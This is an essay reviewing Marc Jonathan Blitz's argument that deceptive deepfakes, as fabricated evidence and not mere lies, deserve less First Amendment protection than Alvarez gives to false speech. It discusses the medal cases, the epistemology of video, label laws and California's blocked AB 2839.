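# Marc Jonathan Blitz on Deepfakes and the First Amendment

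## The right to lie, and the case for extending it to deepfakes

In *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods* (2020), Marc Jonathan Blitz asks whether the American constitutional right to lie includes a right to fabricate evidence. Blitz wrote the article as Alan Joseph Bennett Professor of Law at Oklahoma City University. According to an author biography at PYMNTS, a payments industry news site, he studies how courts should apply the First and Fourth Amendments to new technology, from drones to virtual reality.

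The First Amendment bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled for the first time that this freedom extends to deliberate lies, at least where they do no serious harm. A deepfake is video or audio made or altered with machine learning to look or sound like a genuine recording. Well-known examples show Barack Obama warning about deepfakes and Richard Nixon announcing the deaths of the Apollo astronauts in 1969, in speeches neither man gave. Many legal scholars have treated deepfakes as a visual form of lying, with the same constitutional protection as verbal lies. Blitz thinks this is wrong for most deceptive deepfakes, because viewers believe them based on what they seem to record, not on anyone's word. However, considerable case law supports the view he opposes.

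### *United States v. Alvarez*

Xavier Alvarez joined the board of a California water district in 2007. At his first public meeting he said he had served 25 years as a marine and received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the country's highest award for valor in combat. He had never served in the military. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a federal crime to claim a military decoration falsely, with up to six months in prison, or a year for the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to challenge the statute. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him six to three, though no five justices agreed on the reasoning. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that Alvarez had also lied about playing hockey for the Detroit Red Wings, and that he seemed to want respect, not a job or money.

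Free speech lawyers separate coverage from protection, a distinction that Blitz takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. An act is covered if the First Amendment applies to it at all, and protected if the Amendment also shields it from a given law. Burning a pile of old papers is normally not covered, so a town can ban bonfires without meeting any free speech test. Burning a draft card in protest is covered, but a court must still decide whether it is protected from a ban.

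The outcome at that stage depends heavily on how strictly the court reviews the law. Under strict scrutiny, which Kennedy called "exacting," the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Blitz describes this test as almost impossible to pass. Intermediate scrutiny requires only that the interest be important and that the law not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Neither test applies to an act outside the First Amendment's coverage, so it matters a great deal whether a deceptive deepfake counts as speech at all.

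Kennedy, writing for himself and three colleagues, reasoned that a law punishing people for the content of their speech is presumptively invalid unless the speech belongs to one of a few historic categories, such as incitement, defamation, fraud and true threats. False speech in general is not one of them. The government cited earlier opinions in which the Court called false statements worthless, but Kennedy answered that all of them came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other "legally cognizable harm," meaning harm the law has traditionally recognized. He treated perjury and the impersonation of officials in much the same way, because those lies corrupt trials or the workings of government. The Stolen Valor Act, by contrast, punished lies about medals simply because they were false, even if they were whispered at home. If Congress could do that, Kennedy saw nothing to stop it from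 listing other subjects on which lying would be a crime, and he invoked Orwell's Ministry of Truth.

Kennedy then applied exacting scrutiny, and the Act failed. He accepted that the government had a compelling interest in the integrity of the medal, but the government had offered no evidence that liars like Alvarez lowered the public's opinion of military honors. It had not shown why ridicule and rebuttal would not be enough, given that Alvarez's neighbors already thought he was a phony before the FBI began to investigate. It also could have published an online database of recipients so that anyone could check a claim.

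Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but applied intermediate scrutiny. He also called this proportionality, because courts consider whether a law's harm to speech is out of proportion to its justification. In FindLaw's text of the decision, Breyer conceded that false statements about easily checked facts contribute less to public debate than true ones. He would keep strict scrutiny for laws about false claims in areas like history, religion and science. But he thought some lies were useful, such as those that spare embarrassment or calm a panic, and he worried that the government would prosecute selectively. It might charge a pacifist who falsely claims to be a war hero and leave alone everyone else who tells the same lie. Most laws against lying avoid this problem by requiring proof of injury or by covering only settings where injury is likely, but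 this one covered even boasting in a bar. Breyer thought a narrower statute, together with a public register of awards, would probably be enough.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas. He argued that a false statement of fact has no First Amendment value of its own, and that courts should protect it only where punishing it would deter people from saying things that do. He saw no such danger in the Stolen Valor Act, which covered lies about facts within the speaker's own knowledge. Alvarez's lawyer admitted at oral argument that the Act would chill no truthful speech. To show the scale of the problem, Alito cited a Library of Congress oral history project in which 24 of the 49 people who identified themselves as Medal of Honor recipients had not received the medal.

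The two sides disagreed most directly about whether a database could expose the lies. Alito pointed out that the Defense Department had told Congress it could list only certain top honors awarded since 2001. Kennedy replied that a private society already ran a searchable online list of Medal of Honor recipients. Kennedy seems right about that medal, which had been awarded only 3,476 times, and Alito about the many lesser decorations the Act also covered. Six justices had based part of their case for tolerating the lie on the existence of a trustworthy record that would expose it. Congress responded in 2013 with a new Stolen Valor Act limited to lies told for gain, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article on *United States v. Alvarez*.

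### Deepfakes as visual lies

Blitz imagines Alvarez backing up his story with a video that splices together real clips of President Reagan handing out medals and one deepfake, in which Reagan praises Alvarez's courage and hangs the medal around his neck. In 1994 it took a film studio to show President Johnson decorating Forrest Gump, but now an amateur can attempt something similar. None of the opinions in *Alvarez* deals with deception by video, so extending the ruling to this clip requires showing that the clip is speech. Blitz sets out several independent arguments that it is.

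One argument relies on social convention. The Supreme Court treats certain practices as "inherently expressive" even when they carry no message that can be put into words, as with Jackson Pollock's paintings or Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. A practice qualifies when people share an understanding that it is a way to express themselves. People now share clips on social media much as they share comments, and the law professor Seth Kreimer has argued that captured images have become part of cultural and political discourse. If that is right, the First Amendment covers sharing a video, and no court needs to ask what a particular clip means.

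A clip that failed on this ground could still qualify under the Spence test, which courts use to decide when conduct counts as speech. In *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a college student had hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol attached, and he explained at trial that he wanted to protest the killing in Vietnam. The Court asked whether he intended a particular message and whether his audience was likely to understand it in the circumstances. Nearly everyone would have, because antiwar protest was constant at the time. Many videos also pass this test. A clip of a medal ceremony can convey that recipients deserve the nation's respect, especially if the person who posts it adds a caption to that effect.

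This second argument is narrower than it looks. In Blitz's example, the message that passes the test is an opinion about medal winners, but the video deceives viewers because they believe a camera was present when Reagan spoke. A court could accept that the opinion is speech and still question whether the forged footage is too.

The argument also draws on cases about factual recordings. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), someone had illegally intercepted a call in which a union leader talked of going to opponents' homes and blowing off their front porches, and the tape was later played on the radio. Federal law imposed liability for passing on such recordings, but the Court held that the government could not apply it to the people who had broadcast this one, because the tape was speech on a matter of public concern. In a 2012 case involving a different Alvarez, the Seventh Circuit, a federal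 appeals court, held that people also have a right to record police officers in public, since a right to publish recordings would mean little without a right to make them. By the same logic, the First Amendment protects a painter's brushes and would protect deepfake software as a tool for making video.

But the *Bartnicki* tape and the footage at issue in the Seventh Circuit were genuine, so these rulings establish only that government may not easily stop people from making or sharing a true record. A right to fake one requires a further premise, which defenders of the visual-lie view take from *Alvarez*: if speakers may use falsehoods in words, they may use them in other forms of expression too. That inference is the weakest step in the argument, and Blitz rejects it because viewers do not believe a recording on anyone's word.

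The law professor David Han's work offers a reason to accept it. He argued in 2012 that part of being an autonomous person is controlling how one appears to others, and that this "assumes some element of deception," because everyone presents different personas to different audiences. On this view, Alvarez was adding fictional episodes to the story of his own life, and a deepfake of the ceremony would tell the same story in another medium. The argument is strong for that video but much weaker for a deepfake that shows a political opponent taking a bribe, because its maker is controlling how someone else appears.

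### What the visual-lie view would let the law punish

Scholars who take this view still consider deepfakes dangerous. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, list dozens of harmful uses, from sabotaging a business rival before a merger to releasing a fake recording of a candidate on the eve of an election. Blitz reports that they nonetheless start from the premise that deepfakes implicate freedom of expression even though they involve intentional falsehood, and that they use *Alvarez* to work out what government may do. Brown (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Weaponization of Disinformation*, calls deepfakes frightening, but also calls the rush to regulate them frightening because the same software serves parody, entertainment and political commentary. Blitz cites Brown for the position that making deepfakes is itself a protected activity.

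Protection under *Alvarez* is only a presumption, however, and Kennedy's categories defeat it in many of the worst cases. A deepfake that tricks someone out of money is fraud. One that shows a businessman meeting a foreign agent, as in Blitz's example, can be defamation, and its maker can be sued. Using a deepfake to pose as a government official falls under the laws against impersonation, which Kennedy expressly left in place.

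A faked emergency is harder to classify because it need not defame anyone or take anyone's money. Chesney and Citron imagine a video of officials announcing an imminent missile strike on Los Angeles, and they point to Hawaii, where an emergency management employee set off a false alert by mistake in early 2018. Blitz thinks a ban on such videos might be one of the rare laws that pass strict scrutiny. He cites a 2012 Ninth Circuit ruling on hoax anthrax mailings, in which the judges said that false information suggesting terrorism "is not a simple lie" because it diverts emergency crews and terrifies its targets. A ban that satisfied Kennedy would almost certainly satisfy Breyer, whose concurrence mentions existing laws against false reports of attacks and catastrophes among the narrower statutes he contrasted with the Stolen Valor Act.

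A deceptive deepfake that does no particular harm to anyone stays protected. A video of its maker shaking hands with a president he never met, for example, is the direct equivalent of Alvarez's boast. Blitz objects that such clips, though harmless individually, together wear down trust in genuine recordings, and that neither Kennedy's test nor Breyer's easily covers a harm that no single video causes. One could stretch "legally cognizable harm" to include it. But as the law professors Alan Chen and Justin Marceau have observed, nearly every lie that someone believes does some harm, so a test that counted all of it would leave very little of the right to lie.

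### Two proposals to replace *Alvarez*

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher and legal scholar, had already argued that ordinary lies damage trust. In *Speech Matters* (2014), which Blitz discusses at length, she writes that deliberate misrepresentations "undercut the warrants we have to accept each other's testimonial speech." She means that every lie weakens people's grounds for believing what others tell them, even if it harms no identifiable person. She argues that the justices in *Alvarez* missed this because they looked only for particular harms to particular people, and she concludes that lies have no free speech value.

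Shiffrin has an ingenious reply to Kennedy, who applied exacting scrutiny because the Stolen Valor Act targeted content. She denies that it did so in the usual sense, since the same sentence was lawful or criminal depending on what the speaker believed. A man who mistakenly thought he had won the medal could say so freely. One who knew better could say it too, provided he made his disbelief plain, for instance by sarcasm or by publishing the claim as fiction. The Act therefore required speakers to be sincere but did not ban the claim itself. This is a better answer to the charge of content discrimination than to Breyer's fear about the pacifist, because prosecutors still choose whose sincerity to challenge. Shiffrin recognizes this danger and would keep a modified form of intermediate scrutiny for laws against lying, because of the political risks of enforcing them and not because she sees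 any worth in the lies.

Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School wants a smaller change. In *Falsehoods and the First Amendment* (2020), he gives existing doctrine "two and a half cheers" and agrees that a general ban on false information would be unconstitutional, even if the penalty were one dollar. But he objects to the plurality's reliance on old categories, and writes that 2012 already "seems like a generation ago." A false statement can fall short of libel and still ruin a life or damage an election, and he doubts that the marketplace of ideas will correct it. People tend to be swayed by what they hear without allowing enough for the speaker's motives or ignorance, and falsehoods appear to spread faster online than truths.

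Sunstein proposes a replacement test in a 2021 book that Blitz quotes. Officials could restrict a falsehood if they show that it threatens "serious harm that cannot be avoided through a more speech-protective route." Serious harm can include nontraditional kinds, such as damage to the ways people find out what is true. Courts would weigh the speaker's state of mind along with the size and likelihood of the harm. Deepfakes get less protection than words under this test because Sunstein regards them as "in a sense" self-authenticating, meaning that part of the mind stays convinced even after the viewer has dismissed them. The government might therefore have grounds to regulate a fake video even when it could not regulate a written sentence making the same claim.

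A test of serious harm would sacrifice some of the certainty that Kennedy wanted. His opinion repeated the Court's earlier warning against weighing the social costs and benefits of speech case by case to decide whether the First Amendment covers it, and the test invites a good deal of such weighing. Sunstein's requirement that officials first try less restrictive means reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Blitz would keep *Alvarez* for ordinary spoken and written lies and apply something close to Shiffrin's rule to fabricated evidence.

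## Whether viewers can still rely on video

Blitz argues against a right to fabricate evidence on the ground that a liar asks people to take his word, while the maker of a deceptive deepfake passes off his own work as a camera's record of events. This argument assumes that people generally trust what a camera records. If that trust is no longer reasonable, a faked video of a medal ceremony seems more like any other boast. Blitz raises this objection himself and spends a good part of the article answering it.

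### Why a clip might be just another claim

Amateurs can now fake footage of a medal ceremony, so perhaps nobody is justified in believing such footage on sight. The legal scholar Robert Post distinguishes speech that audiences should question from sources they may depend on, such as navigation charts. Because of deepfakes, video may no longer be a source people can depend on. Viewers would then have to act as their own "watchmen for truth," a phrase Blitz takes from Justice Robert Jackson.

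Blitz accepts that video was never a pure record, since filmmakers have always chosen and cut their shots to suit a story. But he thinks editing used to have a limit. Someone making a documentary about the Andes decided where to point the camera and what to leave out, but did not design the mountains. With deepfake software, a filmmaker can design the mountains too. Viewers of the older film had reason to doubt its emphasis, but much less reason to doubt that what it showed existed.

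Another version of the objection depends on where people find video. A shop owner can trust footage from the shop's own camera, or from a security company that vouches for it. People who see the same footage posted by a stranger on social media have no such assurance. Blitz compares this to medical advice. Patients can rely on their own doctor, who owes them a duty of care, but they can't rely in the same way on a physician who posts advice to the public. On this view, a clip that enters public debate becomes part of somebody's argument, and the First Amendment leaves viewers to judge it for themselves. This version is harder to answer than the point about technology, because it would apply even if deepfakes were rare.

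Blitz replies that using something to support an argument does not give people a right to falsify it. Someone who points to a crime scene to prove that a murder took place has no right to stage one with a fake corpse. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the case of a man who burned his draft card in protest, the Supreme Court called a ban on forging draft certificates "clearly valid," and Blitz sees no sign that the ban would be invalid if the forger produced the card in a public debate. These examples show that some records keep their legal protection in public debate, but not that video is one of them, since millions of people edit video and nobody expects people to edit draft cards.

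### Equilibrium adjustment

Blitz bases his main reply on a theory about the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that when new tools greatly expand or shrink police power, courts change the level of constitutional protection to restore the earlier balance, a process he calls equilibrium adjustment.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police used a thermal imager to detect heat from a house where Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under lamps. They did not go inside, so a rule that required a warrant only for physical entry would have allowed the scan. The Supreme Court required a warrant anyway, because otherwise technology could gradually erode the privacy of the home. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Court considered a rule that let police search whatever an arrested person was carrying, such as a wallet or a cigarette box. It required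 a warrant to search phones because a smartphone holds the kind of information that people once kept in files at home.

The adjustment can also favor the government. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police without a warrant looked down from an airplane into a homeowner's yard, where marijuana was growing behind high fences. The Court allowed this because police had long been able to observe yards from public vantage points, and a fence could not make the yard as private as the house.

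Blitz finds something similar in free speech law. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a hacking magazine that had published code for defeating DVD copy protection. The court agreed that the code was speech, because programmers read it to learn. But a computer can also run the code to open a digital lock, and the court let the government restrict that use as it would restrict skeleton keys. Blitz thinks the First Amendment likewise balances speakers' freedom to say what they like against audiences' need for some sources they can trust without checking. Deepfakes let speakers take over those sources, so he thinks courts should restore the balance by denying fake records the protection that *Alvarez* gives to lies.

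Unlike opening a lock, however, changing what someone believes is often speech. Blitz anticipates this objection and answers that falsification can also fall outside the First Amendment when an audience needs to rely on the source, as with navigation charts. That answer already assumes that video is a source of this kind, so equilibrium adjustment does not give an independent reason to think that fake video falls outside the Amendment. But it does give courts a reason not to conclude that new software settles the matter in the forger's favor.

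The Fourth Amendment cases also differ from a deepfake case in who has to obey the ruling. In *Kyllo* and *Riley*, the police were using or exploiting the new technology, and the Court could tell them to stop, which gave people back much of the privacy they had lost. A ruling that deceptive deepfakes are not protected speech would only permit legislatures to act against forgers, some of whom are anonymous or abroad. It would not by itself make any video more reliable.

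### Retreating to safer sources

Viewers could instead rely on sources with better safeguards. Laws against hacking already protect a store's camera archive, and nothing in *Alvarez* allows a forger to break in and swap the files. Chesney and Citron imagine companies that would keep tamper-proof video logs of their customers' lives, so that the victim of a deepfake could produce a certified alibi. Social media platforms could keep deepfakes off their sites, much as Apple and Google control what runs on a phone. People could still fabricate whatever they liked outside these protected sources and platforms.

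Blitz does not reject this entirely, but he thinks it asks too much of viewers. He cites the legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam, who noted that anyone can escape surveillance by "retiring to the cellar," sealing the windows, switching off the lights and keeping quiet, but argued that nobody should have to live like that to have privacy. Similarly, Blitz argues, people have not kept their ability to rely on video if they must investigate every clip before believing it, because much of the value of a recording was that they could believe it automatically.

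Blitz concedes that authentication would be an adequate substitute if it took viewers little extra effort. His case against safe zones is therefore practical, and an easy, reliable check built into every phone would weaken it considerably. He doubts that such a check would keep working, because the advances that help people catch fakes also help forgers improve them.

### Unearned medals

Two federal appeals courts have had to decide whether showing people false evidence differs from telling them a lie. Both cases arose under a ban on wearing military medals without authorization, which Congress has since repealed. The Supreme Court struck down a companion ban on false claims in *Alvarez*.

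Michael Hamilton served just over nine months in the Marine Corps in the early 1960s, saw no combat and received no awards. In April 2010 he came to a ceremony for Vietnam veterans wearing numerous medals he had not earned, on the uniform of a rank he had never held, according to the opinion in FindLaw's *United States v. Hamilton*. The Fourth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2012. According to LexBlog's *Falsely Wearing Military Medals* (2012), the judges treated wearing medals as expressive conduct, which normally calls for intermediate scrutiny, but held that the ban would survive even exacting scrutiny because false wearers dilute the worth of real awards. They distinguished *Alvarez* partly by reasoning that speech can answer what people hear but, in a line Blitz quotes, "may not effectively counter that which a person sees."

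The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2016. Elven Swisher, a former marine, had worn a Purple Heart and a Silver Star that he never received. The First Amendment Coalition reports that the court ruled for Swisher eight to three and that Judge Sandra Ikuta wrote, "wearing a medal has no purpose other than to communicate a message." The majority applied Breyer's intermediate scrutiny and found the ban too broad, according to the UNC School of Law. Circuit Barrister's *Ninth Circuit* (2016) summarizes the dissenters' view that wearing a medal was substantially different from saying one had won it.

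Blitz sides with the Fourth Circuit. He asks why the government can protect official identity cards from forgery but not medals that serve the same function. He adds that federal law still bans the unauthorized manufacture of medals. If the First Amendment protected wearing a fake medal, it would presumably give some protection to making one too.

The Fourth Circuit reasoned that visible evidence is harder to rebut than words, but it upheld the ban while still treating the display of medals as expression. Blitz wants to go further and place fabricated evidence at least partly outside the First Amendment's coverage.

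The two cases also offer mixed support for Blitz's theory. Hamilton's words were enough to persuade both the organizer of the 2010 ceremony and a psychologist. The organizer invited him to give a speech because of what he had said about his awards, before the event at which he wore them. The psychologist had earlier diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder after listening to his invented stories of combat. In Swisher's case, by contrast, the Department of Veterans Affairs was persuaded by a forged record, as Blitz's theory would predict. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Swisher* (2016) reports that the department reversed itself after receiving a new document that listed the awards he claimed. The department denied compensation when it found out that the document was fraudulent.

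### Whether the camera ever earned this trust

Blitz borrows the philosopher Regina Rini's idea that recordings are an "epistemic backstop," a source people can use to check one another's claims. Rini thinks recordings can do this because people have not had to trust another person to believe one. Joshua Habgood-Coote disputes this in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023). Habgood-Coote is responding to Rini, but the objection also bears on Blitz's argument, which depends on a similar contrast between a record and somebody's word.

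Habgood-Coote argues that relying on video is like relying on a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer does not have to trust any particular person, but does rely on the many people who designed, built and maintained it. Viewers of video similarly depend on shared norms about how people shoot, edit and present footage. A deceptive deepfake breaks those norms, but so does slowing down a clip or passing it off as footage of a different event. Deepfakes therefore make an already imperfect source less reliable, rather than changing it from something like direct perception into something like hearsay.

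The history of photography supports this. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits in which ghosts appeared beside the sitters, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, the French photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of Paris Commune atrocities by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real communards. Filmmakers used toy boats to fake naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898, and that year the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes.'" Newspaper photographers later built a professional identity around accuracy, and "faker" became an insult. This change in standards did more than any change in the camera to make people trust news photographs.

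This history makes equilibrium adjustment harder to apply, because it is unclear which period's level of trust courts should restore. But it also supports Blitz's argument, because if trust in recordings comes partly from rules against faking and penalties for breaking them, law can help maintain it.

Habgood-Coote's further reassurance that most deepfakes look terrible is out of date. One example of a bad deepfake is a 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky in which the head sits off-center on the neck. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky report in *Deepest Fakes* (2026) that ordinary people cannot tell current deepfakes from genuine footage and that even experts have trouble.

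### How courts handle evidence that anyone can fake

Diamantis and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, begin with the worst case, fakes that cost nothing to make and that nobody can detect by examining the file. They call these "deepest fakes." They cite an earlier article by Blitz but not this one, so their conclusions are relevant to his argument but do not respond to it.

According to a definition from the philosopher Don Fallis, a video carries information that an event happened if the video is more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. If V is the video and E is the event, P(V | E) must be greater than P(V | not E). Suppose the chance of such a clip existing is 50 percent if the event occurred and 1 percent if it did not. The clip is then strong evidence, because it is 50 times more likely to exist if the event occurred. If easy faking raises the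 second figure to 25 percent, the ratio falls to two, and if the figures become equal, the clip is no evidence either way. Genuine videos lose value as evidence along with fake ones, which is the harm to trust that worries Blitz.

Yet courts have always depended on evidence that anyone can fake. They rely on witnesses even though people who try to tell lies from truths are right only about 54 percent of the time. Medieval courts avoided judging between conflicting oaths by making the accused carry a hot iron for nine paces, then checking three days later whether the burns were infected. After the church withdrew its support for such ordeals in 1215, juries took over, and the law came to bar witnesses with an obvious motive to lie, including the parties themselves. Legislatures began to lift these bans in the 1840s. Modern trials instead test testimony by cross-examining witnesses and comparing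 what they say with the other evidence.

Courts dealt with photographs in a similar way. In 1881 New York's highest court compared a photograph to a painted portrait, which a jury could see if other testimony established that it was a good likeness. Diamantis and colleagues expect courts to treat video much the same way. They imagine a woman filming her dog when two cars collide in the background. Her footage shows that one driver had a green light. Anybody could generate such a clip, but a jury has good reason to believe hers because she has no stake in the lawsuit, she testifies that she filmed it, and the original is still on her phone. Rini and Blitz, however, want video to serve as a check on witnesses, and in this example the video's credibility depends on the witness.

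The same approach limits what Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend, the advantage wrongdoers gain when they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of Kamala Harris's large rally crowds were not real. The tactic has fared poorly in court. Diamantis and colleagues cite a 2020 Illinois ruling and a 2023 Virginia ruling in which appeals courts refused to doubt recordings merely because someone could have altered them. These rulings are weak evidence about the general public, though, because voters scrolling through a feed usually can't demand proof of tampering as a judge can.

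That difference is the main problem with applying lessons from the courtroom to other viewers. The article predicts that viewers will learn to ask where a video came from, whether the source is trustworthy and whether other sources confirm it, as they have learned to do with text on the internet. A jury has lawyers to assemble this information and time to consider it. Someone watching dozens of clips in an evening would have to do the laborious checking that Blitz says cannot replace automatic trust. Diamantis and colleagues also accept that jurors may come to distrust all video, and regard this as the system working as intended. But that distrust could harm an innocent defendant whose only alibi is a genuine recording.

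How much the loss of trust in video matters also depends on whether fake footage deceives people more than the same falsehood in words. The Fourth Circuit's claim about what people see is plausible, but the findings that people are poor at spotting both lies and deepfakes cannot confirm it, because they do not compare the two directly.

### What a ban could restore

Diamantis and colleagues call bans on deepfakes "toothless" against perfect fakes because they think nobody can be punished for a video that looks genuine on inspection. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If jurors can use testimony and surrounding facts to decide whether a video is authentic in a dispute over a car crash, they can use the same kinds of evidence to decide whether a defendant forged one. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof, but a prosecutor might have messages in which the forger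 discussed the plan, or witnesses who were with the supposed subject at the time. The consultant behind robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, whom the article itself mentions, faced criminal charges and a large fine.

The law may be able to reduce the number of fakes, but no statute can make viewers believe what they see once they have learned to doubt it. Blitz's comparison with *Kyllo* makes restoring their trust look easier than it is. In Fallis's terms, having fewer fakes would lower the chance that a convincing video of an event exists when the event never happened, and so make genuine recordings more informative. The gain would depend on how many forgers the law could identify and deter, and on whether viewers noticed the improvement. It would be smallest for anonymous clips from abroad, where viewers have the least other information.

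## Whether the law can target fake video without controlling opinion

Kennedy feared that a government free to punish any lie could decide what counts as truth in public debate. Blitz thinks a law against deceptive deepfakes can avoid that danger, because officials would have to decide only whether a camera recorded an event, without judging anyone's opinion about it.

### Fiction, false records and mixtures

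Blitz would give full First Amendment protection to people who openly use deepfake software to tell stories or illustrate arguments. For example, if a campaigner showed Miami underwater to warn about global warming, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny to stop it.

Blitz thinks, however, that the First Amendment may not apply at all to a deepfake that poses as untouched security footage, just as it does not normally protect someone who forges a government identity card. His one exception is for laws that are not viewpoint-neutral. If the government punished only the fakes that supported beliefs it disliked, he thinks courts should apply strict scrutiny.

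Many deepfakes mix fabricated evidence with art or political argument. Courts sometimes handle mixed works by asking which element predominates, for example whether a sidewalk vendor's painted clothing is mainly art or mainly merchandise. Blitz prefers to accept that a video can be both fabricated evidence and art or argument, and to apply intermediate scrutiny so that government can act against the deception but not the ideas.

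Blitz builds on cases in which speech is combined with something the government may control. The Supreme Court let the government punish David O'Brien for burning his draft card to protest a war, because the government's interest in draft records had nothing to do with his views. Police can likewise clear marchers from an intersection to keep traffic moving, whatever their message.

*O'Brien* is an imperfect model, because burning a draft card is a physical act and a deepfake deceives people through what it depicts. Blitz therefore adds *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), in which the Court struck down a ban on fighting words that covered only insults based on race, religion and a few other grounds. Applying its reasoning to threats, he argues that a ban has to depend on content, since nobody can identify a threat without knowing what it says, but must not depend on the speaker's politics. If a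 caller threatens a drone manufacturer with a deadly attack, prosecutors can charge the caller for the threat but not for opposing drone warfare. Blitz wants courts to separate the fakery in a video from its politics in the same way. This reasoning shows how to keep a deepfake law neutral. It doesn't establish that the government may pass one, because the Court had already placed threats outside the First Amendment's protection and has not done the same for fabricated footage.

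Blitz takes his model of intermediate scrutiny from *Corley*, the case about code for unlocking DVDs. The Second Circuit upheld the restriction because the government had a substantial interest in protecting copyrighted films and could do little to protect them if people were free to share the code. In deepfake cases, Blitz expects courts to readily accept that preventing deception is an important interest. The outcome would usually depend on whether the law restricted substantially more speech than necessary. A ban would often fail because requiring a label would be enough to prevent deception. Even a label requirement could fail if viewers had easy ways to spot fakes themselves. The government might then be limited to supporting private authentication systems, for instance by punishing people who forge the systems' marks.

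Breyer also used intermediate scrutiny in *Alvarez*, but Blitz's scheme would give government more room to regulate in two ways. First, Blitz might exclude a purely fabricated record from First Amendment coverage, leaving only the requirement of neutrality, whereas Breyer applied the Amendment to every lie he discussed. Second, Breyer would return to strict scrutiny for falsehoods about subjects such as history and religion. Blitz would not, because he thinks a forged record is no harder to regulate when it concerns a public controversy. He would protect deceptive deepfakes only to give "breathing space" to people who use the same technology for art or argument, which is closer to Alito's reasoning than to Breyer's.

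### Labels and compelled speech

A label requirement makes people say something they might prefer not to say, and the Supreme Court has called compelling speech at least as threatening as restricting it. The Court allows more compulsion in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it held that government could require commercial speakers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception.

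In a 2020 article that Blitz discusses, the election law scholar Richard Hasen proposes a "truth in labeling" law that would require large websites and social media platforms to mark altered videos as "altered." Hasen relies on *Zauderer* and thinks the label would meet the Court's conditions because whether a video has been altered is a matter of fact.

Blitz agrees that the label is factual, but he doubts that *Zauderer* applies, because a political deepfake is not an advertisement. Hasen answers that platforms host videos as part of a business. Blitz objects by imagining that Congress orders platforms to check every user's claim to have earned a military medal against a government database and to add a note when the user's name is missing. Courts would be unlikely to treat that as a rule about commercial speech, because the user's claim is unrelated to what the platform sells. Blitz therefore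 defends labels under intermediate scrutiny, but a court would first have to accept that a deepfake differs from an ordinary lie.

In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, the journalism scholars Stewart and Littau offer a more conventional basis for requiring labels on election deepfakes. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on political spending by corporations and unions but was more favorable to disclaimers, which burden speech without suppressing it. Stewart and Littau conclude that labeling requirements are the deepfake rules most likely to survive in court. If they are right, a state can defend these requirements without Blitz's distinction between lies and fabricated evidence.

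Labels may not do much good, however. Stewart and Littau point out that malicious forgers would not use them properly. They also cite the legal writer Alexandra Tushman, who notes that a forger could label the genuine video "manipulated" and release the fake unlabeled. If Sunstein is right that part of the mind still believes a video the viewer has dismissed, even an accurate label would leave some of the video's influence in place. That would weaken Blitz's case for preferring labels to bans, since courts need not prefer a milder measure that doesn't work.

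### When the deception is the art

Some art succeeds only if it fools people for a while. People who play a game of spotting deepfakes have chosen to be deceived, and Blitz thinks government should rarely protect them. Orson Welles gave his radio audience no such choice in 1938, when he presented H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* as breaking news of an alien landing and, by Blitz's account, terrified thousands of listeners. A modern artist could get a similar effect with a deepfake of the president announcing an invasion.

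Blitz would apply viewpoint neutrality and intermediate scrutiny here too. The government may have little reason to intervene if the artist corrects a hoax before anyone acts on it. If viewers predictably rely on the fake, its artistic purpose should not prevent the government from protecting them. The compromise is reasonable, but an artist would have trouble applying it in advance because so much depends on how the audience reacts.

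Labels are also a poor solution for this kind of work. The network introduced Welles's program as a drama, but people who tuned in late missed the announcement. Repeating it every minute would have reached them, but it would also have ruined the play. Blitz accounts for this by asking courts to consider whether a restriction does grave and unnecessary harm to the artist's autonomy, so his usual preference for labels over bans would not be enough to decide such a case.

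### The Kamala Harris parody

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan," made a video in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire." He released it as a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it on X without saying so. California then passed AB 2839, a law against "materially deceptive" election content. The term meant audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record.

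The law applied to content that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, and that was reasonably likely to harm their reputations or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label disclosing the manipulation. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text. Stewart and Littau report that when Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, he found that such a label would fill the whole screen in Kohls's case.

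In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently blocked California's AB 2839. The state had argued that the law covered only content passed off as an authentic record of real events, which is close to Blitz's position. But the court held that the law discriminated by content, because it applied only to certain topics and made the legality of speech depend on its truth. The court also found that it discriminated by speaker, because broadcasters and candidates posting about themselves faced looser rules than people like Kohls.

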